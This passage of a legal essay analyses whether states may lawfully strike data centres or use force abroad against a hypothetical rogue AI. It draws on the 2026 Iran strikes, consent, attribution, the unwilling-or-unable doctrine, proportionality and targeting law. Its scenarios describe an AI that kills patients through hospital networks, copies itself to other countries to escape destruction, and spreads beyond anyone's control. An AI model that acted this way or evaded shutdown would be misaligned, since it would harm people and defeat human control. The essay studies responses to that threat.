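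UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned both the US-Israeli strikes on Iran and Iran's counterattacks, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission on Iran found that the strikes "run counter to the UN Charter", according to The Kathmandu Post's *Iran war breaks UN Charter, strike on school shocking, UN probe says* (2026).

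The Council's members were more cautious. In the United Nations' summary of the emergency meeting of 28 February, *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, four of the fifteen members (China, Colombia, Pakistan and Russia) criticise the strikes and the United States defends them. The other ten blame Iran, warn of escalation or call for talks, and none of them takes a clear position on whether the strikes were lawful. On 11 March, the Council passed a resolution condemning Iran's attacks on its neighbours, but it passed none condemning the strikes that had started the war.

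Shany and Cohen also collected statements that governments made elsewhere:

| Position on the strikes | Governments |
|---|---|
| Outright support | Albania, Australia, Canada, Ukraine |
| Support for the aims, no view on legality | Germany, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand |
| Legal criticism, but with the blame on Iran or a claim that security justified the strikes | Belgium, France |
| Condemnation or rejection of their legality | China, Italy, Russia, Spain, and the African Union, which also condemned Iran's response |

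These are only the governments that commented, and most of them did not take a definite side. Most African states did not react individually, although the African Union did, according to the Wikipedia article *Reactions to the 2026 Iran war*.

Even the strongest supporters of the strikes on Iran avoided the American legal argument. The Canadian and Australian prime ministers both supported the United States in "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon", but neither claimed in their statements that Iran was about to attack anyone (Just Security, *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*, 2026).

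Governments' decisions about their military bases are better evidence of their views than their statements, because those decisions had negative consequences for them. Spain refused to let the United States attack Iran from jointly operated bases, and Britain allowed the use of its bases in the region only to defend states that Iran was attacking. Germany did not restrict the use of American bases on its soil.

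### What the silence proves

Silence is stronger evidence of acceptance in 2026 than in 2007, because the strikes were public, the attackers had stated their legal claims, and governments had every opportunity to respond. These circumstances come closer to meeting the International Law Commission's conditions, but many governments had strong non-legal reasons to keep quiet. Some feared American tariffs, and European governments depended on American help against Russia. Iran had also killed thousands of protesters in January, and it fired on neighbouring states once the war began. A government that stays silent for such reasons has not necessarily accepted a new rule.

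Some of the most supportive statements suggest the opposite. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies" but mentioned "our reservations". Belgium's foreign minister accepted that the operation did not comply with international norms but still thought it was justified. Shany and Cohen call this view "illegal but legitimate" and compare it to the reaction to NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo. A government that takes this view admits that the rule exists, so its support is not evidence that the rule has changed.

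The argument that the law has loosened rests on how states' reactions have changed: the Security Council condemned the first strike unanimously, the second met with near silence, and the latest drew open support from several governments that usually defend the Charter. The German lawyer Steiger, who considers the 2026 strikes a clear breach, accepts that the law can change if states increasingly recognise new exceptions. Shany and Cohen go further in Just Security, suggesting that the Council's inability to act should arguably have led to a wider right of self-defence, because a state facing a threat to its existence otherwise has to wait until the attack is imminent or has begun. They concede that courts and most lawyers have moved the other way.

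Others argue that repeated breaches by powerful states do not make the conduct lawful. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, Khachatryan recalls that the United States lost the Nicaragua case and vetoed enforcement of the judgment, yet the law survived. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Rechtsansichten hinsichtlich der US-amerikanischen und israelischen Militärangriffe gegen den Iran* (2026) quotes Paulus, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, who argues that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, so states would have to confirm any new interpretation universally. It also quotes Dannenbaum and Hamilton, who deny that "muted responses" create the conditions for legal reform. According to the paper, the prevailing view is that all of the 2025 and 2026 operations were unlawful.

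The second view is the better account of the law, mainly because the supporters have not agreed on a rule. Israel relied on a last chance to act and an existing conflict, the United States on decades of hostility, and Canada on the need to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A court could not derive a single exception from these arguments. Israel and the United States also kept claiming self-defence, which confirms the ban on force under the reasoning in the Nicaragua case. But if a state can satisfy the self-defence exception by describing its enemy's record since 1979, the ban may remain law yet prevent very little.

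Military power does not give a state's practice extra legal weight. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that the practice behind a new customary rule must include that of states whose interests are specially affected. For strikes on nuclear or AI facilities, those include the states that might be bombed. Power matters more to how other states respond. A permanent member of the Security Council that destroyed an unpopular government's AI project could expect mild criticism and no resolution, while a weaker state that did the same to a popular government might face a resolution condemning it, much as Israel did in 1981.

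### How well the nuclear analogy fits AI

All four strikes hit programmes run by the government of the country under attack, as in case 2. They are much less useful as precedents for case 1, where the AI belongs to a company, and provide no precedent for acting against the five uninvolved host states in case 3.

A large data centre is at least as easy to find as a reactor because it needs a lot of power and cooling. But satellite images cannot show what its chips are computing, and a dangerous training run may look exactly like a harmless one. The acting state in case 2 could show the Council a photograph of the building, but its evidence of what happens inside would probably be secret.

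With Iraq and Iran, other governments could also check such claims against inspectors' reports. In 1981, those reports favoured Iraq. In 2025, the finding that Iran had breached its inspection duties helped Israel politically, although such a breach is not an armed attack. In 2026, Russia's delegate told the Council that the IAEA had never reported that Iran might be developing nuclear weapons. No agency has comparable powers to inspect AI projects. The acting state could therefore argue that Resolution 487 protected an inspected reactor and does not cover an uninspected training run. Without inspectors, however, it has only its own agencies' assessment that the project is dangerous. If the host offered to let outside experts in, a strike would look much more like the one on Osirak.

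Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian uses, but the line between peaceful and dangerous work is clearer for uranium. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. Iran had enriched some of its uranium to 60%, so the United States could complain in its 2025 letter that Iran was enriching beyond any civilian need. AI has no such agreed figure. A system that could escape human control might also design medicines, and the state hosting it would claim the same right to peaceful technology that the Security Council recognised for Iraq.

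Having only one target helps the acting state in case 2. A strike on one data centre could be more limited, closer to the strike on the single reactor at Osirak than to the thousands of attacks on Iran in 2026. In case 3, the acting state would need five separate operations, and missing one copy could make the other four operations pointless.

Timing also makes the case for striking the system in case 2 stronger than Israel's case for striking the reactor. Even with a working reactor, Iraq would still have had to produce and extract plutonium, build a warhead and find a way to deliver it. The system in case 2 might be able to act as soon as it is finished, without a missile or an aircraft. But a short deadline strengthens the case for a strike only if an attack would follow once it passed. Israel also had only weeks before the reactor could start, and this persuaded nobody on the Council.

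The biggest difference between an AI and the targets of earlier strikes is that software can be moved elsewhere before a missile arrives. Bombing a reactor destroys equipment that takes years to replace, although even the strikes on Iran did not remove all of the danger. As of September 2025, inspectors could not verify what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium, Opinio Juris reported. A finished AI is far easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. It fits on a single drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer it in about half an hour.

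The host can copy the model before training ends, because developers regularly save the unfinished model so that they can resume after a fault. If the acting state strikes on day 20, the host may already have a copy elsewhere that is only a day short of completion, and will then need only enough chips to continue. To justify the strike as necessary, the acting state would have to show that it could still stop the system rather than briefly delay it. Diplomacy makes this harder to show, because the host can use any time given for negotiation to make a copy.

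## Acting on the soil of a state that has not attacked

In cases 1 and 3, a strike would land in a country whose government has not attacked anyone. The simplest solution is to get that government's permission. In *Crossing Your Neighbor's Rubicon*, Sonn thinks military lawyers should always advise asking for permission, even when their forces only want to cross a country on the way to a target.

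### What the host can agree to

Consent need not be written, so a state can give it quickly. A telephone call is enough if the person consenting can speak for the state, as a head of government or foreign minister can. The director of a cybersecurity agency may answer sooner, but can consent only if the government has delegated that power. The state must consent before the operation. If it agrees only afterwards, it gives up its complaint but does not make the operation lawful.

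A host state can withdraw its consent without any formalities. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda argued that its troops had been in Congo by invitation. Congo had let them fight rebels near the border from 1997. In July 1998, President Kabila announced the end of all foreign military presence, but named only the Rwandans. Uganda argued that Congo had to formally denounce a border protocol to withdraw its consent. The court found the announcement ambiguous but held that no formalities were necessary, and that Congo had withdrawn its consent by 8 August at the latest, when a summit at which it accused Uganda of invasion ended.

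The judges also held that Congo's consent, even if it had never been withdrawn, would have covered only action against rebels on the eastern border. A later ceasefire agreement set a timetable for foreign troops to leave, and Uganda read this as permission to stay until then. The judges disagreed, because accepting a timetable for withdrawal did not mean that Congo had consented to the troops' presence.

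A host that lets the acting state delete an AI from named servers has therefore not agreed to a search of other customers' files, let alone to a missile strike. If the host's foreign minister withdraws consent during the operation, the acting state must stop or find another justification. Silence is risky to rely on. The judges did treat Congo's failure to object as a sign of consent, but that followed months of open cooperation between the two armies. A government does not consent merely by leaving a message unanswered for three hours.

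### Whose act the harm was

Without consent, the acting state would like to show that the AI's attack was the host's own act. The rules for this are in the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States* (2001), and a lawyer would work through them in order:

1. Is the operator part of the state? Article 4 covers state organs, such as a ministry or an army, and Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Under Article 7, their official acts count as the state's even when they exceed their orders.
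2. If not, did the state instruct, direct or control the operator? This is the test in Article 8.
3. If not, did the state later acknowledge the conduct and adopt it as its own? This is the test in Article 11.

The second test is hard to meet. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, explains that instructions are specific orders, while direction is guidance short of an order. The International Court of Justice requires "effective" control and has rejected the looser standard of "overall" control. Tsagourias takes effective control to mean that the attack could not have happened without the state's contribution. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, armed and trained the contras, but the judges did not treat the contras' abuses as American acts.

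A state must also do more than approve of an act to adopt it as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the court held that the occupation had become an act of the state. By contrast, Tsagourias thinks Iran did not adopt the attacks of 7 October 2023 when its president reportedly congratulated the leader of Hamas afterwards.

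A private AI company fails the first test in nearly every country, even if it has a licence, a tax break or a contract with the army. In case 1 the acting state would therefore need evidence of government orders or effective control, which it doesn't have.

Whether a state-funded laboratory's conduct is attributable to the state depends on who runs the laboratory. A defence ministry's own laboratory is an organ of the state. No court has applied Article 7 to a machine that exceeded its instructions, but a ministry could hardly deny responsibility for its system on that ground, since it would be responsible for an officer who disobeyed orders. A university group with a government grant is normally not an organ, and funding alone does not amount to control. "State-backed" in case 2 could describe either arrangement, so the agencies need to find out who gives the project its orders.

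The rules are hard to apply to a system that no one directs, because Articles 4, 5 and 8 concern organs, entities and persons, and software is none of these. A lawyer has to look for something that people did, such as releasing the system or keeping it running. Article 11 is more promising because it refers simply to "conduct". A government that took over the data centre, let the AI keep attacking and claimed the results as its own might satisfy Article 11, regardless of who or what began the attack.

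The UN's 1974 definition of aggression offers another way to treat the host state as an attacker. A state commits aggression if it sends armed bands to carry out grave attacks, or if it has "substantial involvement" in them. The International Court of Justice has read this narrowly since the Nicaragua case. Tsagourias objects that the drafters replaced the narrower phrase "open and active participation" with these words and meant them to cover even toleration. On that reading, a host that knowingly kept supplying electricity to the AI might count as an attacker. The drafting history supports Tsagourias, but the court's judgments do not. The definition also concerns "armed bands, groups, irregulars or mercenaries", which all consist of people, so it may not cover an AI.

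### Self-defence when no state attacked

If the harm isn't the host state's own act, the acting state has to argue that self-defence also covers attacks by others. Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the armed attack. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another, and noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks it faced to a foreign state. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal disagreed with this reading. The opinion is also a weak precedent for cross-border attacks, because the court relied partly on the threat having come from territory Israel controlled.

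A year later, the Congo case raised the cross-border question directly. Rebels based in Congo had attacked Uganda, but the International Court of Justice found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. Given that finding, the court saw no need to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. The acting state in case 1 would rely on that open question and argue that its target is the AI system, not the host state.

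A state that claims self-defence should make sure its written orders match that claim. Uganda's high command justified its operation in a document that cited "legitimate security interests" and listed five aims, only one of which responded to anything that had already happened. The judges quoted the document at length and found those aims inconsistent with self-defence.

Governments have gone further than the court. After al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and Britain told the Security Council that they were acting in self-defence in Afghanistan. But the campaign also targeted the Taliban government, and lawyers still dispute whether the United States was attributing the attacks to Afghanistan because the Taliban had harboured al-Qaeda. The campaign against Islamic State in Syria from 2014 is a clearer precedent, because the coalition said it was fighting the group,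 not the Syrian state. In 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court called it "at least tenable" to read Article 51 as covering attacks by non-state actors.

### The unwilling or unable doctrine

Most of the states that bombed Islamic State in Syria had to explain why they did not need Syria's consent. Several relied on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that a victim may use force against an armed group on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Terranova traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war may act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral state will not or cannot remove them. Britain made a similar argument about the *Caroline* in 1842, when its envoy, Lord Ashburton, complained that an American militia regiment had looked on while rebels fired from an American island.

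The table combines a 2016 survey by Chachko and Deeks, which Terranova reports, with Tsagourias's list of objections raised at an informal Security Council meeting in 2021.

| Position on the doctrine | States |
|---|---|
| Explicit support | Australia, Britain, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, United States |
| Implicit support | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
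| Used or backed such force without a clear position | Among others Denmark, Egypt, France, India, Jordan, Norway |
| Rejection by 2016 | Cuba, Ecuador, Syria, Venezuela |
| Objections in 2021 | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka, Vietnam |

Russia's place in the first row is out of date. In 2002 it used the doctrine's language about Chechen rebels in Georgia, but in 2014 it said that operations in Syria needed either Syria's consent or the Security Council's approval. Thirteen supporters, one of which has since changed its position, do not establish a general practice accepted as law, so a state that relies on the doctrine alone is relying on a contested claim.

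Tsagourias supports self-defence against non-state actors but rejects basing it on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which allows force on a host state's territory when the host will not or cannot stop the threat. Nobody has defined "unwilling" or "unable" or settled what proof a state needs. The doctrine also doesn't explain why a host that attacked nobody loses its right to refuse the use of force on its territory. Bethlehem's principles remove the need for consent when the host is unwilling or unable to act, but Tsagourias finds that they give no legal basis for doing so.

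Tsagourias proposes a different theory with two parts. First, self-defence is an independent right, not an exception to the ban on force, so it doesn't matter that the ban binds only states. The fact of an armed attack triggers the right, whoever carried it out. Second, the defender must target the actual attacker, and Article 21 of the state responsibility rules then excuses the incidental breach of the host state's sovereignty.

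The text of Article 51 supports the first part, but the second is less secure. The International Law Commission left open whether Article 21 excuses harm to third states, and the International Law Association's committee considered a strike on a group inside another country to be a use of force under Article 2(4), not just a breach of sovereignty. Tsagourias replies that host governments have mostly complained about sovereignty, and that the defender has no hostile intent towards the host.

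An acting state should be careful with the argument about intent, because it cannot judge its own strike by intent while judging the AI's conduct by effects alone. Tsagourias also uses the argument to suggest that the defender's strike is not an armed attack on the host. But if a lack of hostile intent can keep a missile strike from being an armed attack, the host can argue that harm done by an AI was not an armed attack either, because nobody intended it.

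The International Law Association committee's version of the doctrine is the most defensible. It treats the doctrine as part of the necessity requirement in self-defence. A victim state that has a right of self-defence must still consider whether the host state is able and willing to end the attack, because force is unnecessary if it is. The doctrine therefore limits the right of self-defence, which the acting state must establish on other grounds.

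### Whether the doctrine fits software

Terranova considers armed groups that use AI as a weapon and predicts that poorer states will often be unable to stop them, because defences cost more than attacks. The present doctrine would then expose those states to foreign force through no fault of their own. Terranova would therefore drop "unable" from the doctrine. A victim state would first have to offer the host help, and could use force only if the host refused both to act and to accept enough help. The host could set limits on that help, for example by admitting engineers but not soldiers.

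This would be a clear improvement, but it removes less of the old doctrine than it seems to. Terranova also lets the victim go beyond the agreed help, without the host's approval, if the victim decides that the help is not enough. A host that cooperates fully but fails would still be open to force, as it already was under the "unable" test.

Unlike the groups that Terranova has in mind, an AI acting alone has no members to arrest, no leaders to negotiate with and no will that the law recognises. Most of the usual signs that a host state is doing its job, such as prosecuting or extraditing attackers, have no equivalent for software. The AI's lack of legal personality is a smaller obstacle, because armed groups are not bound by the ban on force either and many states still accept self-defence against them. But Tsagourias's theory requires an author of the attack, and it's doubtful that software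 can be one. The company could be the author if it were using the AI as a weapon, but in case 1 it may well be trying to stop the system too.

"Unable" also means something different here. Belgium justified its strikes in Syria on the ground that the Syrian government did not control the area held by Islamic State. The host in case 1 controls the area around the data centre, its power supply and probably access to the building. If it cannot stop the AI, the more likely causes are a lack of expertise, confusion over who may give the order or fear of cutting off other users. Outside help can solve the first problem and a clear decision can solve the second, without a military strike.

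A host is most likely to be unable to act when the AI has spread to machines that nobody can find, but then the victim state probably cannot act either. Terranova usefully proposes that, if states keep the "unable" test, a victim should publish facts showing that it can do what the host cannot. If the victim lacks that ability, using force on the host's territory would violate the host's sovereignty and leave the AI running.

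### What the host must know and do

Even a host state that did not attack has a duty to act. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* in the Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with serious loss of life. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania had known of the minefield and given no warning. It held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

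The central issue was whether Albania knew about the mines. The judges did not presume that it knew just because it controlled the waters, and they did not require it to prove otherwise. But because a victim can rarely gather evidence inside another country, they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the strait closely and had fired at passing ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours and brought the minelayers within about 500 metres of the shore. The court's experts sent a boat without lights past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it.

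It is harder to show in this way that a data centre's host knew of an attack. An AI attack can't be heard from the shore, and governments don't normally monitor what private servers compute. They also stay unaware when a company delays reporting an intrusion, as OpenAI did for a month in the Medicare case. The acting state can solve much of this problem by sending the host a precise warning with server addresses and logs, after which the host can no longer plead ignorance. The International Court of Justice added that a state asked about such an act cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and may have to explain what inquiries it has made.

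The host's duty then depends on how much time it has. The judges accepted that Albania might have had too little time to notify all shipping. But its lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which was long enough to warn them, and "nothing was attempted". By the same reasoning, an AI's host should quickly pass on whatever would help the victims protect themselves, such as which hospital networks the system is probing, even if a shutdown takes longer. A host that tries everything reasonable and fails has not broken its duty.

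Breaking the duty is unlawful, but it isn't an armed attack. In the Congo case, attacks from Congolese territory did not entitle Uganda to use force against Congo. In the Corfu case, Albania owed compensation for failing to warn ships about the mines, not for laying them. Britain's navy swept the strait for mines in November 1946 without Albania's permission. The judges held unanimously that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Britain was removing a real danger from the waters of a state that had failed in its duty. They treated Albania's failures only as extenuating circumstances. A negligent host may face countermeasures, but these must not involve force.

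Some scholars think the host's duties begin much earlier. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm may be irreversible. They consider it a general principle of international law and use it to interpret the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as not kill them.

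If they are right, a host could break the law by letting a company train a dangerous system without oversight, even before anyone knows of an attack. This would fill a gap in the Corfu rule. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle is still disputed, and human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, while the victims in case 1 live abroad. The argument also concerns regulation, and failing to pass a law on AI safety is even further from an armed attack than failing to warn a ship. The argument would be most useful in case 2, where it would give the acting state a legal basis for demanding inspections.

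### The 48 hours in case 1

The host accepts that it must act, so its request for 48 hours is not a refusal. The request also does not prove that the host is unable to act. Whether it is reasonable depends on what happens during those hours. If the forty deaths occurred over two days and people kept dying at the same rate, about forty more would die during the wait.

The acting state should therefore make separate requests for a full shutdown and for cutting the AI's outside connections. A full shutdown may well take 48 hours if the host's hospitals also depend on the building, but cutting the connections should take far less. The acting state can ask the host to cut them within an hour or two, offer engineers and share its evidence, and accept a 48-hour wait for the full shutdown. A host that agrees is neither unwilling nor unable to act, and once the attack stops, the acting state has nothing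 left to defend against.

If the host leaves the system connected and also turns down help, its request amounts to a refusal. Under Bethlehem's principles, a host is unwilling if it rejects a reasonable and effective plan. The hardest case is a host that sincerely tries and fails while patients keep dying. Supporters of the present doctrine would allow force then, and Terranova would too, after real cooperation. Mexico and China would not, because the attack is still not the host's act. The acting state's better argument is that necessity depends on whether waiting will work, not on whether the host is to blame. But this assumes that an attack by software gives rise to a right of self-defence, which no court has accepted.

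### Five hosts in case 3

When the AI spreads to five states, the acting state needs a separate justification in each. One government's refusal is not evidence that its neighbour would refuse. Suppose that each copy is still taking part in the attack and that the five states respond as follows.

| Host | Response | What the acting state may do there |
|---|---|---|
| A | Removes its copy within hours | Nothing further |
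| B | Allows remote deletion on two named servers | Delete the copy on those servers only |
| C | Lacks experts but accepts foreign engineers | Help; force is unnecessary |
| D | Cannot find its copy and does not answer offers of help | Use force only if the doctrine is good law and the acting state can find the copy itself |
| E | Knows where its copy is and leaves it running | Use force only if the doctrine is good law, though here the case for it is strongest |

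Host E has broken its duty of due diligence, but host D may not have, because it may not know enough. Neither has carried out an armed attack. In both countries, remotely deleting a copy without damaging anything else may not count as a use of force, in which case the acting state would not need to rely on self-defence. If a copy is dormant, the acting state must also show that the copy is part of the attack and not merely the same software.

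A missile aimed at host E may have to cross a sixth country. Sonn notes that the Israeli aircraft that bombed Osirak flew through Jordanian and Saudi airspace without permission, and that the Security Council's resolution condemned the strike without mentioning the crossings. Sonn concludes that such transit can be lawful under certain conditions. The Council's silence is weak support for this, because its members had a much larger breach to deal with. There is also a practical risk that a country that detects missiles overhead may act before it learns where they are going.

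## Limits on the force used and on the choice of target

Even if the harm done by the AI is an armed attack and the acting state may respond on the host's territory, self-defence covers only force that is necessary and proportionate. The law of armed conflict separately restricts what the state may hit, and this restriction is the bigger obstacle when no army uses the AI.

### Whether anything short of force would work

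Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, says that necessity depends on whether the victim could reasonably protect itself by negotiation, sanctions, police action or its own cyber defences. The victim does not have to try alternatives that it could reasonably expect to fail. Before striking, it should normally demand that the attack stop, unless the demand would be futile.

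Once an attack is under way, Roscini accepts an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that peaceful means are inadequate. This makes sense for an invasion, because negotiation won't stop an advancing army, but it fits cyberattacks less well, because a victim can sometimes stop one from within its own systems. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, lists firewalls, patches and intrusion detection among the alternatives to force. If they would "reliably and completely thwart" the attack, neither a missile nor a forcible cyber operation is necessary.

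In case 1, the acting state therefore has to ask whether it can disconnect its hospitals and power stations from the networks that the AI uses. If that would end the harm, bombing another country is probably unnecessary, even if doctors have to work on paper for a week. If disconnecting would save only half the patients, it does not meet O'Meara's standard and force remains an option. If the damaging code is already inside the hospitals' own machines, disconnecting them will not help, but destroying a data centre abroad may not help either.

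Necessity also restricts the choice of target and weapon. O'Meara thinks defensive force must hit the source of the attack, which rules out cyber weapons that nobody can aim, such as a worm that copies itself onto other people's computers. O'Meara also thinks a state may not respond with force until it can attribute the attack to a particular state or group. Taken literally, this would rule out any forcible defence against an AI acting alone. But the requirement exists mainly to stop victims from hitting the wrong party, and a state that has reliably traced the attack to particular servers has removed much of that risk.

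The need for force can also end. In the Nicaragua case, the judges found the American measures unnecessary partly because they began months after El Salvador's government had repulsed the rebels' main offensive. An acting state that strikes a week after the AI has stopped would have to show that more attacks were coming. The Security Council can also remove the need for force, but Roscini argues that its measures suspend the right of self-defence only if they work. A resolution that got the data centre disconnected would end the right to strike it, but one that merely deplored the AI's conduct would not.

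### What proportionality is measured against

Some lawyers compare the response with the harm the victim has suffered. The International Court of Justice seemed to do this in the Oil Platforms case, when it found a large American naval operation disproportionate to the mining of one ship. Most scholars, including Roscini, compare the response with what the victim needs to do to stop the attack. Roscini argues that a victim may need more force than the attacker used, so a cap based on past harm could leave it defenceless. Comparing the response with past harm can also permit too much force. If an AI has killed a thousand people but one command would switch it off, the deaths do not justify a bombing campaign.

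The remaining dispute is whether necessary force can still be disproportionate. Kretzmer, whom Roscini quotes, thinks that proportionality in self-defence is "purely a question of whether the force was necessary". O'Meara disagrees and also counts the overall harm to civilians, other states and the international community. On this view, a response can be excessive even if no lesser force would work.

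Case 1 illustrates the difference, with invented numbers. Suppose again that twenty people are dying each day. A missile would stop the AI but kill 60 people in the host state, some of them technicians and some patients whose hospital relies on the building.

- Measured against the harm suffered, the strike is excessive, because 60 is more than 40.
- Measured only against what is needed to stop the attack, it is lawful if no smaller measure would work.
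- On O'Meara's approach, the harm that the strike prevents matters as well. If the host would shut the AI down in 48 hours anyway, the strike saves about 40 people and kills 60. If nobody else could stop the AI for a month, it saves about 600.

O'Meara gives no formula, and no court would simply subtract one number from the other. Still, a ceiling of this kind seems right when the people who would be harmed live in a state that has attacked nobody. The acting state would also need a good estimate of how long the attack would otherwise last, which may matter more than the death toll so far.

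Lawyers look at the response's duration, location, targets, weapons and damage. During the Falklands war of 1982, Britain generally refrained from attacking the Argentine mainland. In the Congo case, the judges thought that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from Uganda's border was out of proportion to the cross-border raids. Roscini adds that when a non-state group carries out the attack, the victim may not hit the host state's infrastructure, even its military infrastructure, unless the group uses it too. By analogy, the acting state could target the AI's servers and perhaps the cable that powers them, but not the region's electricity grid.

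### When survival is at stake

In July 1996, the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court found that using them would generally breach the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at ...". The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote carried it.

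Roscini writes that, according to the Court, states can use even nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances. That overstates the opinion, because the judges declined to say whether such use would be lawful. Roscini is more careful later, presenting the distinction between ordinary self-defence and a fight for survival only as an assumption about customary law.

A government facing an AI that might kill everyone would argue that its case is stronger than the one the judges had in mind, because no state would survive human extinction. The threat would indeed be graver, but the government would still need an armed attack to respond to, and the judges also held that any force must comply with the law of armed conflict.

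A threat to humanity also differs from a threat to one state in who is harmed by the response. When a state fights off an invader, the harm from its defence usually falls on the invader. If the danger is to everyone, the countries that would suffer from an extreme response are also threatened by the danger, and they may prefer a different response or doubt that the danger exists. The opinion gives one state no authority to choose for them. In case 1, with forty dead, the argument is not available anyway. It might be available in case 3, but only if the copies were threatening to destroy a state, not merely running in several states.

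### Measures that would affect the whole world

In November 2025, RAND published an assessment of three worldwide measures against a rogue AI: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and an AI built to fight the rogue one. Each would do much of its harm in states that have not attacked anyone, so all three would be hard to justify as proportionate.

The pulse would come from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. In 1962, an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse cannot be limited to the machines that run an AI, and a shielded data centre with its own generators might keep working after nearby hospitals have failed. The measure could therefore fail the necessity test regardless of the casualties.

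Disabling third states' machines on purpose also differs from harming those states by accident. O'Meara weighs harm to other states, but assumes the defender is aiming at the attacker. A worldwide pulse works by hitting everyone's electronics, so it would be a use of force against every state below it, and the acting state would need a justification for each.

The legality of an internet shutdown depends on who carries it out. If governments each disconnect their own networks, none of them uses force against another. If one state does it for everyone, by cutting cables or sabotaging routers, it is responsible for the deaths this causes abroad. If a long shutdown caused one extra death for every 100,000 people, because medicines arrived late and emergency services could not coordinate, about 80,000 of the world's eight billion people would die. An AI killing twenty people a day would take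 eleven years to kill as many. A shutdown on that scale could be proportionate only against a much deadlier system, and even then copies of the AI would keep running on the machines they had already reached.

A specialised AI that hunts down the copies could do far less damage if it worked. But to reach copies that nobody has located, it would probably have to search or spread through other people's computers, much like the worms that O'Meara rules out. O'Meara thinks that using a cyber tool may be unlawful simply because the state cannot estimate the harm it will do. The acting state would have to show that it could control its own system while arguing that nobody could control the AI it was hunting. The measure is easiest to defend if governments agree to let the system into networks they have named and there is a way to stop it.

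### When a data centre is a military objective

The law of armed conflict would probably apply from the first strike. Just Security's analysis of the Iranian strikes on Amazon concludes that Iran started an international armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain by bombarding them. An acting state that bombed a data centre without the host state's consent would also start one, however narrow its aims.

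Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either a military objective or civilian, and states may not direct attacks at civilian objects. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, an object is a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but they accept the definition as customary law.

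A data centre usually qualifies as a military objective because of its use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use. Just Security gives storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and running military AI as examples of an effective contribution. Keeping personnel files on park rangers does not count, even if the rangers work for an army agency. Nor is it enough that the owner has a contract with the army, or that the centre once trained a model that the army now runs elsewhere. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

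The attacker also has to assess each building separately, so evidence that one of a company's sites serves the army does not make another site a lawful target. Schmitt (2026) sets out this rule in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, and the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* applies it to Ukraine's strikes on a Russian online retailer.

Many data centres serve soldiers and civilians at once. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that putting military data and models on shared commercial servers makes civilian infrastructure easier to justify as a target and civilian harm harder to contain. Under the prevailing view, if part of a building is a military objective, the whole building is. States disagree about whether damage to the civilian part counts as civilian harm. Suppose an army uses 400 of a building's 10,000 servers. The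 United States and Israel would not count the loss of the other 9,600 as civilian harm, at least if an attacker cannot hit the 400 separately. The ICRC would count it, so in its view the attacker must weigh that loss against the military advantage and try to reduce it.

Both sides count the people in and around the building and foreseeable deaths elsewhere, such as those of patients who lose critical care when the servers fail. Inconvenience alone does not count, and lawyers have not settled whether a lasting loss of service counts if nobody is hurt. The attacker often cannot find out which services a building supports, because operators rarely publish this.

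Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. In the ICRC's view, an attacker that could disable particular servers by cyber means, or hit only the hall that contains them, may not destroy the whole building. The defending state also has duties, and could take steps such as keeping military data out of civilian data centres, putting it in separate modules or at least not mixing it with health records. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that governments make many of these decisions in peacetime, when they choose where to put data centres and how to protect them. The attacker must still meet its own duties even if the defending state chose badly.

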